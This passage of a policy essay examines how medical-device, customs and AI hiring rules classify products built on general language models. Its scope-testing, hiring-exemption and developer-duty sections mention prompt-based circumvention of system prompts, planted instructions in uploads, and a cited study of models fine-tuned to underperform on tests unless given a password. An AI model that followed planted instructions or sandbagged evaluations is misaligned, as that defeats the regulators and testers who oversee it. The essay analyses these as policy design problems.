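| One recommendation where several would be appropriate | A device |
| A specific diagnosis or treatment for sepsis or stroke | A device, because it fails criteria 3 and 4 |
| Emergency instructions to a bystander | A device, unless another FDA policy covers it |

The main result still holds, because all five of the study's emergencies require urgent decisions and the FDA still lists software that detects sepsis or stroke and alerts a professional as a device. The FDA's tolerance for single recommendations doesn't change this, since it applies only to software that meets criterion 4. At most, the agency might now overlook some of the preventive advice that Llama-3 gave and then withdrew.

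The coding has a more basic limitation that doesn't depend on the new guidance. The FDA classifies software by what its maker intends, so a single answer about sepsis doesn't turn a tool for preventive care into a device. Weissman and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the models on a task outside the models' intended use. They measured whether the models could give device-like advice and how easily a user could draw it out. This supports the third and fourth premises of the argument against narrow exemptions, because users could easily draw out such advice and the legal test can miss that ability.

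### Whether a doctor can check a language model's reasons

Criterion 4 could exclude language models on different grounds. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on liability for misdiagnosis by generative AI, argues that a doctor can't review the basis of a model's advice because that basis is a series of calculations about the next word. If the doctor asks for reasons, the model produces more text, which need not describe how it reached the answer. Its citations may be invented or may not support the claim.

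The FDA takes a more permissive view. At the March town hall, an official said a function using a language model may meet the criterion if it gives the professional enough information to independently review the basis for its recommendations. In its guidance, the agency asks for things like a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. It does not ask makers to show every calculation, which little complex statistical software could usefully do.

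The permissive view seems right for advice that a doctor can check against another source. If the tool recommends a vaccine and displays the relevant passage of a national guideline, the doctor can read the passage and decide without knowing how the model produced the recommendation. The objection is much stronger when the model weighs a dozen symptoms and names a rare disease, because the doctor might have to repeat the whole diagnosis to check it. The same chat window can produce both kinds of advice, so there is no single answer to whether the product meets criterion 4.

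### Whoop's blood pressure feature

The decision-support exemption covers only recommendations to professionals, so makers of consumer products can't use it. They may instead rely on another part of the Cures Act, which exempts software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Whoop, which sells a fitness wristband, claimed this exemption for Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that estimates a user's blood pressure.

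The FDA disagreed, and on 14 July 2025 it sent Whoop a warning letter for marketing a device without clearance or approval (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, *Blood Pressure Rising*, 2025). Less than a month earlier, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy had told a congressional committee that he would like all Americans to use wearables. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Warning Letter to Fitness Wearable Sponsor Signals Increased Agency Focus* (2025), the FDA's reasons included that the feature related to diagnosing a disease or condition and that Whoop's marketing implied a causal link between a user's blood pressure reading and wellness results.

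The wellness label was therefore not enough to secure the exemption. The FDA considered what the company's advertising implied and what a blood pressure reading is for. Whoop's feature openly displayed that reading, so the case doesn't involve a general model with hidden abilities. But it shows that a regulator applying an intended-use test can reject the maker's own description of the product.

On 6 January 2026, the same day as the decision-support guidance, the FDA revised its guidance on low-risk wellness products. The National Law Review reports that the agency said it would not focus its oversight on products that measure blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation if they meet certain criteria. The FDA closed Whoop's case with a letter it lists under 17 June 2026.

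FDA's closing letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), bases the decision on changes Whoop had made to the feature and its labelling, as well as on the new guidance. The letter doesn't describe the changes, so readers can't tell from it whether the original feature would have passed. The FDA states only that it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against the feature as modified. It doesn't declare that the modified feature is not a device.

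### ChatGPT Health

The day after the FDA issued its new guidance, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and wellness apps and ask about them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026) describes the product as helping people analyse test results, prepare for appointments and plan diets and exercise. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", as pharmaphorum's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health portal* reports. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* finds similar terms for Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare.

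*AI in Medicine*, from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, argues that a disclaimer about diagnosis can't by itself keep a product outside FDA regulation. It calls the name "Health" misleading for a chatbot whose marketing denies that it can diagnose or screen symptoms. It also points out that the advertisements mention no safeguards against misuse, such as a user trying to diagnose a mystery illness.

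Whoop's case supports the first point, because the FDA looked beyond the company's description. But the agency relied largely on Whoop's marketing and on the feature's obvious purpose. To treat OpenAI the same way, it would need to find a medical purpose in how OpenAI presents the product. The most promising evidence is the offer to explain test results. If a user uploads a blood test showing low iron and asks what it means, any helpful answer will mention possible causes, and it is hard to tell where explanation ends and diagnosis begins.

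The scale of use makes the question more pressing. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that more than 300 million people now ask ChatGPT health questions each week, up from 230 million in January. These are OpenAI's figures, and they don't show how many people want a diagnosis. If one in a hundred did, three million people a week would be using ChatGPT for something OpenAI says it isn't for. The FDA does not appear to have taken any public action over this use.

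A test based on capability would treat ChatGPT Health as a device because the underlying model can suggest diagnoses, but it would also cover ordinary ChatGPT and every other general chatbot. This breadth is one reason to prefer a test based on intended use, despite its weaknesses. A regulator could avoid both extremes by checking how the product responds when users of the ordinary interface describe symptoms and ask what is wrong with them.

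### A specialised model under EU device law

European law has nothing quite like the American exemption. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies*, an article on cancer treatment, explains that the EU classes software that gives doctors diagnoses or treatment suggestions for individual patients as at least a moderate-risk device. A European maker that openly sells such a tool usually has to show that it is safe, and can't avoid this by arguing that doctors will check its advice. The same article says that some chatbots that claim to give patients medical advice are probably on the EU market illegally.

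In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt ask how a provider can fine-tune a general-purpose model for one medical task and then make claims about its safety. The EU's Medical Device Regulation calls for the provider to define, estimate and reduce the risks, and to monitor them in use. They argue that the general capabilities of a specialised model conflict with this approach.

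Suppose a firm fine-tunes a language model to suggest causes of chest pain. The firm can list the ways this could go wrong, such as missing a heart attack, and estimate how often each happens. But a doctor using the chat window can also ask about the dose of a blood thinner, or whether a drug is safe in pregnancy. A risk file that leaves out those questions doesn't describe the product that doctors have, and if the firm tries to include them, it has no obvious place to stop. On this argument, the model has no stable intended use, because its provider can only hope that people keep to the task it was tuned for.

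A defender of the current law could reply that intended use is a legal category, which stays stable as long as the provider's documents do. Doctors have long used drugs and devices for unapproved purposes, and regulators haven't abandoned the category. That is a fair answer to the claim about law, but it doesn't help with risk management. A heart monitor used on the wrong patient still produces a heart reading, whereas a language model used for a new subject produces fluent advice on it, with no sign that the manufacturer never tested it there.

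### Clearance for one use at a time

The argument also depends on the interface. Aidoc, whose software reads medical scans, has obtained FDA clearance for a broad imaging model one indication at a time. An indication is the condition and the patients that a clearance covers. Such a model may recognise far more than any one clearance allows, but if the software shows radiologists alerts only for cleared conditions, they have no text box for asking about others. As with Build A, the provider can access the model's other abilities but the ordinary user mostly can't, so each risk file can cover mainly one kind of alert.

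Clearance by indication is slow, and it is not an exemption. Software that analyses scans fails the first of the four American criteria for exemption, however narrow its task, so the maker needs evidence for each use. The advantage of clearance is that the regulator examines how well the product performs the cleared task and must make a further decision before a new task is added.

Chat is harder to divide this way, but UpDoc has done it. Its app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, and patients talk to it by voice or text. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a language model conducts the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The patient's doctor defines the treatment plan. The FDA cleared the app in December 2025, in the same category as drug dose calculators. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* limits it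 to medication management for these patients.

This design answers part of Onitiu and colleagues' objection. The most dangerous output, the number of units of insulin, doesn't come from the general model, so the company can test the algorithm that calculates it like conventional software. But the conversation remains open-ended. A patient might ask the app about chest pain, and only the prompt, a filter or another part of the wrapper can limit its reply.

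UpDoc calls its product the first FDA-cleared medical software to use language models that talk to patients, but MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Both can be true if the product isn't yet on sale, or if "regulated" use means that the model itself makes the medical recommendation. In either case, UpDoc does not set a precedent for clearing a language model to give medical advice in its own words.

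Weissman and colleagues suggest instead that the FDA authorise "generalized" decision support without tying it to a specific indication. This would match what a language model does, and doctors would no longer be using it off-label when they asked about a different condition. But they concede that nobody knows how best to assess the safety and effectiveness of a product with such a broad use. A regulator can test an insulin calculator against the right doses, but has no comparable set of right answers for a tool that covers all of medicine.

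### Testing whether a device stays within its scope

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a method that could apply to both kinds of product. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the discussion paper isn't draft guidance and proposes no change of policy. It also leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do everything in the paper. The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments.

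The paper compares approving a device to licensing a doctor. Examiners don't test doctors on every case they might meet, and the FDA suggests it could likewise sample a device's abilities. A maker would first run standard tests on the device and then, depending on the risk, confirm the results in more realistic clinical settings. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps firms obtain clearance, the tests would examine the finished device as its maker has configured it, "and not the foundation model standing alone".

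One of the ten proposed test areas is whether the device keeps to its scope. Testers would try adversarial prompts, instructions hidden in the input, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift off the subject. Weissman and colleagues' intern scenario would be a suitable test here. Refusing too much would also count as a failure, so a device couldn't pass by declining everything. The paper also suggests that the maker could repeat the original tests when a supplier changes the underlying model.

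Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points to a gap in the proposal. A maker has to derive its pass mark from the product's design requirements, but the paper doesn't explain how to write those requirements for software whose answers vary. For a scope test, someone would have to decide how many off-task answers are too many. If a diabetes app discussed a patient's holiday plans one time in fifty, that would be a minor nuisance, but it would be alarming if the app gave advice on stopping a heart drug that often.

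The more serious limitation for narrow exemptions is that these tests would apply only to products already regulated as devices. A maker that successfully claims the decision-support exemption wouldn't have to take them, even though the exemption assumes that its product stays within limits. The proposed tests include recognising danger and escalating in time, so a regulated device would score lower if it failed to send a patient with chest pain to hospital. The maker of an exempt tool, however, has a legal reason to have it say as little as possible about the same patient.

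## Classification disputes over vans, game consoles, gun kits and chatbots

Courts and customs officers classified products with removable or easily added functions long before anyone built a hiring tool on a general model. In three well-documented disputes, over vans, a game console and gun kits, the classification depended on how much weight to give functions other than the product's main one, including functions that could easily be added. A fourth dispute, over WhatsApp, directly concerns general chatbots.

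### Ford's removable seats

In 2009 Ford began importing Transit Connect vans into the US from its factory in Turkey. The duty was 25 percent for vehicles that transport goods, but 2.5 percent for those "principally designed for the transport of persons". On a $20,000 van, the duty would be $5,000 at the higher rate and $500 at the lower.

Every van arrived with a second row of seats, and Ford declared them all as passenger vehicles, but many buyers had ordered a two-seat cargo van. Before those vans left the port, Ford's contractor unbolted the rear seats, disposed of them and fixed a steel panel over the footwell, according to the Federal Circuit's appeal judgment in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019). Removing the seats took less than a minute. The seats had seat belts and could probably have carried passengers, but Ford had cut their cost by leaving out the headrests and some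 of the wires that support the back.

Ford won in the lower court in 2017. Under a long-standing rule, customs officers classify goods by their condition at import, and these vans had seats when they arrived. The court considered the seats' later removal irrelevant.

The Federal Circuit reversed that decision in June 2019. It kept the rule about condition at import, but held that "principally designed" also requires a court to consider the maker's intended use for the vehicle. A van belongs in the lower-duty class only if the purpose of carrying people outweighs that of carrying goods. The vans shared a chassis and drivetrain with the Ford Focus, a passenger car, which favoured Ford. However, the area behind the front seats had a bare metal floor and no air vents, speakers or side airbags, which counted against it. Ford's own documents were the most damaging evidence, because its brochures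 sold these models as cargo vans and it had signed a contract, before building them, to have every second-row seat removed and discarded.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2020, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*. In 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle claims over hundreds of thousands of vans. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty* that Ford used "sham rear seats" to avoid the higher duty and also understated the value of some vans. The settlement includes no finding of liability, and a Ford spokesperson disputed much of the government's account, according to Reuters' *Ford to pay $365m in US import tariff evasion case* (2024). Designing a product to qualify for a lower duty is still lawful, according to the customs law blog post *CAFC Orders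 U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019).

The court looked past the van's appearance, which critics of narrow exemptions might like, but its reasoning partly favours the exemptions. It gave the rear seats little weight because nobody was meant to use them. By the same logic, if the maker of a job-application sorter really doesn't intend anyone to rank applicants with it, the model's ability to do so shouldn't change the tool's class. The case helps critics more on evidence, because the court considered contracts, market research and engineering decisions as well as Ford's declaration at the port. A system prompt that forbids ranking would resemble Ford's seats if emails showed that the maker expected customers to get round it.

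### Bicycles that could take wider tyres

The Federal Circuit distinguished Ford's case from one it had decided in 1998, about a tariff class for bicycles "not designed for use with" wide tyres. An importer claimed that class for bicycles shipped with narrow tyres, and argued that customs officers should consider what the manufacturer intended. The court ruled against the importer because it read the word "not" as limiting the class to bicycles whose design made them unsuitable for wide tyres or incapable of taking them, and a buyer could have fitted wide tyres to the imported bicycles.

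"Principally designed for" requires a court to weigh a product's purposes, so a secondary ability may not matter, but under the bicycle wording, "not designed for use with", one unwanted ability can be enough to exclude the product. California's exemption for video-game bots that "cannot discuss" self-harm resembles the bicycle wording. The 1998 decision therefore gives some support to the strict reading of that exemption, under which a character restricted only by a system prompt doesn't qualify. The support is limited because a tariff case doesn't bind a court interpreting a chatbot law.

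If a recruiter can get a ranking from Build B, the chat window, by rewording a request, then Build B is like a bicycle that has narrow tyres but could take wide ones. Build A has fixed labels, so it is closer to a bicycle whose frame has no room for wide tyres.

### Whether the PlayStation 2 was a computer

Sony's dispute with European customs authorities was about a product with openly advertised extra functions. The PlayStation 2 played games, DVDs and music CDs, and its owner could program it in BASIC. Sony asked the UK customs authority in August 2000 to classify it as a computer. According to the Court of Appeal's *Sony Computer Entertainment Europe Ltd v Revenue and Customs* (2006), computers entered the EU duty-free, while the duty on video games was 1.7 percent in 2001 and fell to zero by 2004. Sony put the amount at stake at about €50 million.

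Sony therefore wanted officials to give more weight to its product's general abilities, whereas the maker of a narrow AI tool wants them to give less weight to the tool's general abilities. Sony had a good technical argument because the tariff defined a computer mainly by what it could do, including being "freely programmed in accordance with the requirements of the user". The parties later agreed that the PlayStation 2 met this definition. An explanatory note also excluded such machines from the games class, even if they could play games.

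The European Commission nevertheless classified the console as a games machine in July 2001, and Sony challenged the decision in *Sony Computer Entertainment Europe v Commission*. The High Court's *Sony Computer Entertainment Europe Ltd. v Customs and Excise* (2005) explains the 2003 judgment of the EU's Court of First Instance. The tariff did not define video games, so the EU court distinguished them from other goods by an objective characteristic, their intended use. It drew on an earlier case in which pyjamas remained pyjamas even though somebody might wear them outside bed. It held that video games were products "intended to be used, exclusively or mainly, for playing video games", even if they had other uses. The court judged Sony's intention from how the company configured, imported, sold and presented the console.

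The court also refused to exclude the console from the games class on the basis of the explanatory note. The note wasn't legally binding, and following it would have narrowed the class the tariff had set. The PlayStation 2 could therefore meet the definition of a computer and still be classified as a games machine.

Sony won the case anyway, because the Commission had relied on the wrong rule. It had classified the console by the function that gave it its "essential character", but that rule refers to a product's materials or components, not its functions. The court annulled the regulation for that error without ruling that the console was a computer.

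Sony gained little from the victory. A World Customs Organization committee voted 28 to 9 for the games class, according to the Court of Appeal, and the UK courts refused to restore a temporary ruling in Sony's favour. GamesIndustry.biz's *Sony loses appeal in Customs and Excise case* reports that Sony therefore did not get its €50 million refund.

Customs law also has a rule for products with no main function: if two classes fit equally well, officers choose the one that comes last in the tariff's numbering. According to the High Court, most EU member states would have applied this rule to the PlayStation 2 because they thought none of its functions was more important than the others. It would still have been classified as a game console, since games come after computers in the tariff. The rule is arbitrary, but officers can use it to classify even a product that does several things equally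 well, as many chatbots do.

The principal-function test would favour the maker of a job-application sorter, whose tool would still count as a filing tool if people mainly used it for filing. But the EU court considered how Sony had configured the console as well as how Sony had described it. If a regulator applying the AI Act could also consider a tool's configuration as well as the provider's documents, Build A's fixed labels would support its maker's account, while Build B's open text box would raise doubts about whether its main purpose is filing.

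### Gun kits that need half an hour's work

In *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, the US Supreme Court considered whether a product can belong to a class before it is finished. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearms dealers to have a licence and carry out background checks. Some companies had begun selling kits that buyers could assemble into unmarked guns at home. In 2022 the federal firearms agency, ATF, issued a rule that treated certain kits and unfinished gun parts as firearms, and opponents challenged it in court.

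The act covers any weapon that "will or is designed to or may readily be converted to" fire a projectile, as the ABA Journal quotes it. It also covers a weapon's frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism. The court upheld the rule by seven votes to two on 26 March 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, the court held only that covering products that people can readily convert into working guns or frames is "not facially inconsistent with the act". The court therefore ruled on the rule as a whole, not on every product ATF might apply it to.

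Under Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion, a kit must be a weapon and must be readily convertible into a working gun. For the first requirement, the majority relied on ordinary language, in which people often name an unfinished object after its intended function. The Federalist Society's summary gives the example of a disassembled rifle, which is still a weapon. The court's main example was a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which contained every necessary part and had an obvious purpose.

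For the second step, the majority compared the effort of completing the kit with that of converting a starter gun, which the act names as a firearm. A starter gun fires blanks to begin a race and needs modification before it can fire bullets. SCOTUSblog's report of the opinion lists the factors as time, effort, expertise and specialized tools. By those measures, completing the kit required no more than converting a starter gun, even if it took "perhaps a half hour of work". Gorsuch acknowledged that other kits may need more time or skill, and left open how incomplete a kit must be to fall outside the act.

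Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented. Thomas argued that an unfinished frame is not a frame and that a kit of parts does not meet the act's definition of a firearm. Alito objected to the majority's use of a strict standard for challenges to a whole rule, under which the challengers lost because some products the rule covered were firearms. The Federalist Society's *In Bondi v. VanDerStok, the Supreme Court Missed an Opportunity* adds that Congress had repeatedly declined to extend the act to kits. The challengers also argued that if a nearly finished part counts as the finished one, ordinary AR-15 rifles might count as machine guns because somebody could convert them.

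Of the tests in these cases, the gun-kit test comes closest to a test of reachable capability. It uses the starter gun as a benchmark and specifies what kinds of effort to compare. But the majority relied on the kit's obvious purpose as well as its ease of conversion, and it was hard to imagine why anyone would buy the kit except to build a gun. A general model inside a filing tool has many harmless uses. If a hiring law copied both steps, Build B might stay exempt however easily recruiters could get rankings, because ranking isn't the tool's obvious purpose. If the law copied only the ease-of-conversion step, it would cover Build B, but also ordinary chatbots and many office assistants.

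### WhatsApp's ban on general chatbots

WhatsApp lets businesses run automated accounts through a paid service. In October 2025 its owner, Meta, changed the service's terms to bar general-purpose chatbots starting in 2026. A business could still use AI if it was incidental to what the business offered. An airline, for example, could have a language model answer questions about bookings, but an AI company couldn't offer a general assistant. The terms let Meta decide which category a bot belonged to.

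This line depends on the business that runs the bot, and hardly at all on what the bot can do. An airline's bot may run on the same model as a general assistant and help a passenger with her son's homework, but it is still incidental to selling flights. That is sensible if the rule is meant to limit the load on WhatsApp's systems, one of Meta's justifications, because a few homework questions add little traffic. The same test would work poorly for a rule meant to prevent a harm that a single answer outside the bot's task could cause.

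Some businesses would have been hard to classify. A company that sells travel plans written by a language model could call itself a travel business, but a competitor might call it an AI business with one subject. Meta offers its own assistant on WhatsApp, so it could benefit from classifying another company's product as general. By contrast, a provider that claims the EU's hiring exemption benefits from classifying its own product as narrow.

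Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms in December 2025, and Brazil's did the same in January 2026. Meta initially responded by exempting phone numbers from those two countries. It also tried to satisfy the European Commission by letting rival chatbots return for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

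On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to give rival AI chatbots free access to WhatsApp within five working days. It was the Commission's first temporary order of this kind since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, Chan reports, and Meta could be fined up to 10 percent of its annual revenue if it doesn't comply. Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal.

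The Commission later published its full decision. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that the fee restored meaningful access. The Commission objected to keeping general chatbots out on competition grounds, so its order doesn't establish whether the distinction between main and incidental AI could have worked if a neutral party had applied it.

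### The four tests applied to the job-application sorter

The next table applies each test to the three builds. The first three rows show whether the product would count as a tool for ranking applicants. The last row shows whether Meta's terms would have barred the product as a general chatbot if the employer had offered it to applicants over WhatsApp.

| Test | Build A: fixed labels | Build B: chat window | Build C: weights on the employer's machines |
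|---|---|---|---|
| Principal function (PlayStation 2) | No | No, if its presentation and configuration show that filing is its main use | No |
| Condition at import, plus the maker's design goals (Ford) | No | No, unless the maker planned for recruiters to rank with it | No, unless the maker arranged for somebody to restore ranking after delivery |
| Ease of conversion alone (second step in VanDerStok) | Probably not: ranking ten people would take at least ten doctored uploads | Yes, if rewording a request is enough | Probably, if technical staff can get rankings in a day or less |
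| Main business (WhatsApp) | Not barred | Not barred | Not barred |

Only the conversion test clearly distinguishes the three builds. The function and design-goal tests give the same result for all three unless there is evidence about the maker's plans, and the result of the main-business test doesn't depend on which model the employer used.

The purposes of these rules explain some of the difference. A customs officer who overlooks the PlayStation 2's ability to run programs has at worst charged the wrong duty. A regulator who overlooks a gun kit may let somebody obtain a gun without a background check. Legislators exempted narrow hiring tools because they thought such tools pose little risk, so ease of conversion is more relevant to that reason than the other tests are. But an unfair ranking is usually less dangerous than an unregistered gun, so a hiring law could reasonably require conversion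 to be easier than gun law does before a product loses its exemption.

### Why converting software is different

A gun kit takes about half an hour to complete, and each additional kit takes nearly as long, so a thousand kits would take around 500 hours. Ford's contractor likewise had to remove the seats from every van.

Software is different because many people can reuse one person's work. Suppose a recruiter spends three hours finding a request that makes Build B rank applicants, then posts it online. If 999 other recruiters each spend ten seconds copying it, the thousand conversions take under six hours in total, and most of the recruiters need no skill. For Build C, an engineer could retrain the model to rank applicants and share the result as a small file that would work for every employer that had received the same weights.

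The time the first conversion takes is therefore a poor guide to how easily others can repeat it. A restriction that takes an expert a week to break offers little protection if the expert publishes a method that anybody can copy. Build A is more resistant to this kind of copying because a recruiter who reuses a successful planted instruction still has to prepare and upload several files for each group of applicants.

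Copying also helps the maker of a hosted product. Once Build B's provider learns of the request, it can change the prompt or add a filter for all its customers at once. A gun kit's seller can't alter kits that people have already bought, and Build C's provider is in much the same position.

Another difference is that Ford's buyers had to know they were getting a cargo van, so its brochures described one, and the court could use them as evidence. Recruiters don't need to be told that a chatbot can compare ten CVs, so the maker of Build B could benefit from that ability without mentioning it. The maker wouldn't need a plan to do this, so an investigator might find no evidence of one.

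A converted van also stays converted, whereas Build B can rank applicants at ten o'clock and file the next application a minute later with no change to the product. An inspector who examined Build B that afternoon would find the same filing tool the employer bought. The ranking would appear only in the logs, if the provider kept any.

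## How an exemption could be written to survive a general model

The first premise of the argument against narrow exemptions can be either that exempt products cannot cause the harm a rule targets or that they are unlikely to. People who would regulate AI by its use and those who would regulate it by its abilities disagree mainly about which version is right, and so about whether an ability that nobody is meant to use should count against a product.

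### The case for judging products by their use

Legislators punish people who attack others with hammers, not the companies that make the hammers. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about telephones and laptops, whose makers aren't liable for crimes that people plan with them. One reason is that courts rarely hold anyone liable for harm they couldn't have foreseen. On this view, a firm that sells a filing tool shouldn't be liable for everything its model might do when others use it.

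Small firms also can't test everything a general model might do, because there is no single set of right answers to grade it against. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites estimates that bringing a system or model into line with the AI Act can cost as much as €400,000. Supporters of use-based rules can add that the model's original developer already has duties, though in the EU these do little about unfair hiring.

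The hammer comparison came up in 2023, when Germany, France and Italy proposed exempting foundation models from the AI Act. In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, likened the comparison to the slogan that guns don't kill people. The Institute accepted that people contribute to the harm, but argued that limits on developing and distributing a technology can make it less destructive whoever ends up with it. It agreed that small firms can't carry the burden, and concluded that the model's developer should.

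This reply is strong for instructions on making pathogens, one of the Institute's examples, but weaker for hiring, because a developer can hardly stop a model from comparing two CVs while leaving it able to read them. The hammer comparison is also flawed because someone who hits a person with a hammer knows that this is assault, whereas a recruiter who asks Build B for a ranking may not know that the law treats ranking differently from filing.

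### The case for judging products by their abilities

What a product can be used to do affects people more directly than its label does. An applicant ranked last by a filing tool is no better off because the tool wasn't marketed for ranking. Products built on the same model also share its defects. Suppose a general model rates people with career breaks slightly too low, and 200 firms build hiring tools on it. Inspectors examining each tool separately would have to find the same fault 200 times. The Future of Life Institute therefore calls foundation models a "single failure point" and wants developers to test them before supplying them to others.

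Wang and colleagues reply that tests of a bare model predict harm poorly, because benchmark tasks often don't resemble real ones and the same model can behave very differently with different prompts or fine-tuning. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, describe the trade-off without taking a side. Rules for developers are blunter, because most abilities have good and bad uses, while rules for deployers can be more precise but require someone to monitor what people do.

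Wang and colleagues accept rules for developers based on a model's technical properties if three conditions hold: rules about use are demonstrably impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself; and the benefits outweigh the harms. A model that helps design pathogens might meet these conditions. Hiring doesn't meet the first, because the employer is known and a regulator can examine its decisions.

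Curl and Rozenshtein also discuss a principle from the law of damages that responsibility should go to whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. For casual ranking, that is usually the sorter's maker, who can replace an open text box with a list of labels, while for deliberate ranking it is the employer. An unintended ability should therefore count against the sorter if an ordinary recruiter can use it with modest effort. If only the model's developer could bring the ability out, it is little evidence of risk to applicants.

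This supports the "unlikely" version of the first premise and gives legislators something to write into law. The sample clauses below show six ways to write it into a hiring rule.

### Stated purpose with a consistency requirement

> A system is exempt if its provider intends it only for filing applications and if all its instructions, advertising, contracts, demonstrations and default settings are consistent with that purpose.

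The European Commission's draft guidelines already work much like this, but they give less weight to how the provider has configured the product. If the test included default settings, an authority could count the open text box in Build B as a reason not to exempt it, while Builds A and C would stay exempt.

This design takes the least work to apply, because a provider can check its own documents before the first sale. Providers would most likely evade it by leaving expected uses out of those documents. For example, a provider that expects recruiters to ask for rankings can avoid mentioning them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* predicts that providers will be "unimaginative" about what customers might do, partly because a customer who changes a system's purpose can take over the provider's duties.

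### Duties that stay with the model's developer

> The developer of a general model must test it for the listed harms, correct serious faults, and give the test results to every firm that builds on the model, however that firm describes its product.

With this rule in place, legislators could exempt small product makers more generously. The makers of all three builds would have no extra duties, and a bias test could catch the fault with career breaks at its source. But nothing would stop a recruiter from ranking applicants with Build B. The developer of Build C's model could fix the next release but not the copy on the employer's machines.

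A few large developers bear the cost, though litigation may add to it. Wang and colleagues expect lawsuits over fine-tuned models to be long and expensive, because it is hard to separate the developer's contribution from the modifier's.

The easiest way for a developer to evade the duties is to choose flattering tests. It could also train the model to do badly on tests. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4 and Claude so that a password changed how well they performed. If the duties start at a compute threshold, the developer can stay under it by distilling a small model from a large one. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would prevent this by counting the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total. A model trained with 10²² FLOP on the outputs of a 10²⁵ FLOP model would then count as slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP.

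### Enforced limits that pass an off-task test

> A system is exempt if its software restricts it to filing and an independent test shows that fewer than 1 percent of people with a customer's normal access can get it to evaluate an applicant within an hour.

If 20 testers all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 testers without a single success, which would cost €15,000 if each worked one hour at €50. A limit of 5 percent would need only 59 testers and about €3,000, which may be more reasonable for a small firm.

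Build A should pass unless testers plant instructions in the uploaded files and the model follows them. Build B's result depends on its model and prompt, and its maker has no good reason to expect a pass. Build C would probably fail because a customer's normal access includes the weights, which the employer's technical staff could use to get rankings.

A provider could cheat as Volkswagen did when its cars reduced their emissions during tests. For example, it could give the assessor's account a stricter system prompt than other customers get. The assessor should therefore buy the product anonymously. A provider could also commission several tests and submit only the best result, so the regulator should require providers to register each test before it begins.

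### An exemption that lapses when the product changes

> The exemption ends if the model, its weights, its standing instructions or its tools change, unless the provider repeats the off-task test within 30 days and passes.

This clause needs an initial test, and it keeps the result from going out of date. Builds A and B would need retesting whenever the supplier replaced the model. Build A would probably pass again because its labels stay the same, but Build B could lose its exemption through an update its maker didn't choose. Build C's weights don't change unless somebody retrains them. If the employer retrains them, the employer should lose the exemption, not the provider.

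Repeating a €15,000 test after every monthly update would cost €180,000 a year. A workable law would require a short check for small edits to the prompt and the full test only for a new model or new tools. It would also require suppliers to announce changes, since a firm that rents a model may not notice them.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* expects some firms to change a system's prompt but not its weights, so that they can deny having substantially modified it. That is why the clause mentions standing instructions. A maker could still put new instructions in a document that the model looks up and call the document data, so its list should also include stored material.

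### An exemption only for models that are narrow by construction

> A system is exempt if its provider trained every model in it solely on examples of the exempt task.

All three builds fail the training condition because each contains a general model. A small classifier that a firm trained from scratch on filed applications would meet it, but would probably be less accurate, especially if the firm had few examples. The law would still have to limit the exemption to minor tasks, since a program like COMPAS could also meet the training condition.

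Firms would most likely evade the clause by keeping the general model out of the finished product. A firm could have a general model score thousands of job titles, employers and degrees in advance, then sell ordinary software that looks up the scores and adds them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes similar designs as "reverse AI washing", because the seller presents AI as conventional software. Legislators could extend the clause to models that helped prepare the product's data, but this would also deny the exemption to a small classifier trained on filing labels from a general model, even if it could only assign those labels.

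### Registration with audit

> A provider may claim the exemption after registering the system, its model and its limits. The provider must keep logs for six months and show them to the authority on request. The exemption ends if the provider knew, or should have known, that customers regularly used the system to evaluate applicants.

All the builds start out exempt, and whether they stay exempt depends on what customers do. Logs would show rankings in Build B and suspicious uploads in Build A. Logs would work poorly for Build C, because staff who load its weights into other software leave no trace in the product's records.

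The logs would contain applicants' personal data, which would need protection, and the authority would need staff to read them. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the likelihood of getting caught deters people far more than the size of the penalty. If an authority audited one product in a hundred each year at random, a given product would have less than a 5 percent chance of being audited within five years. Complaints from applicants could help the authority choose better targets.

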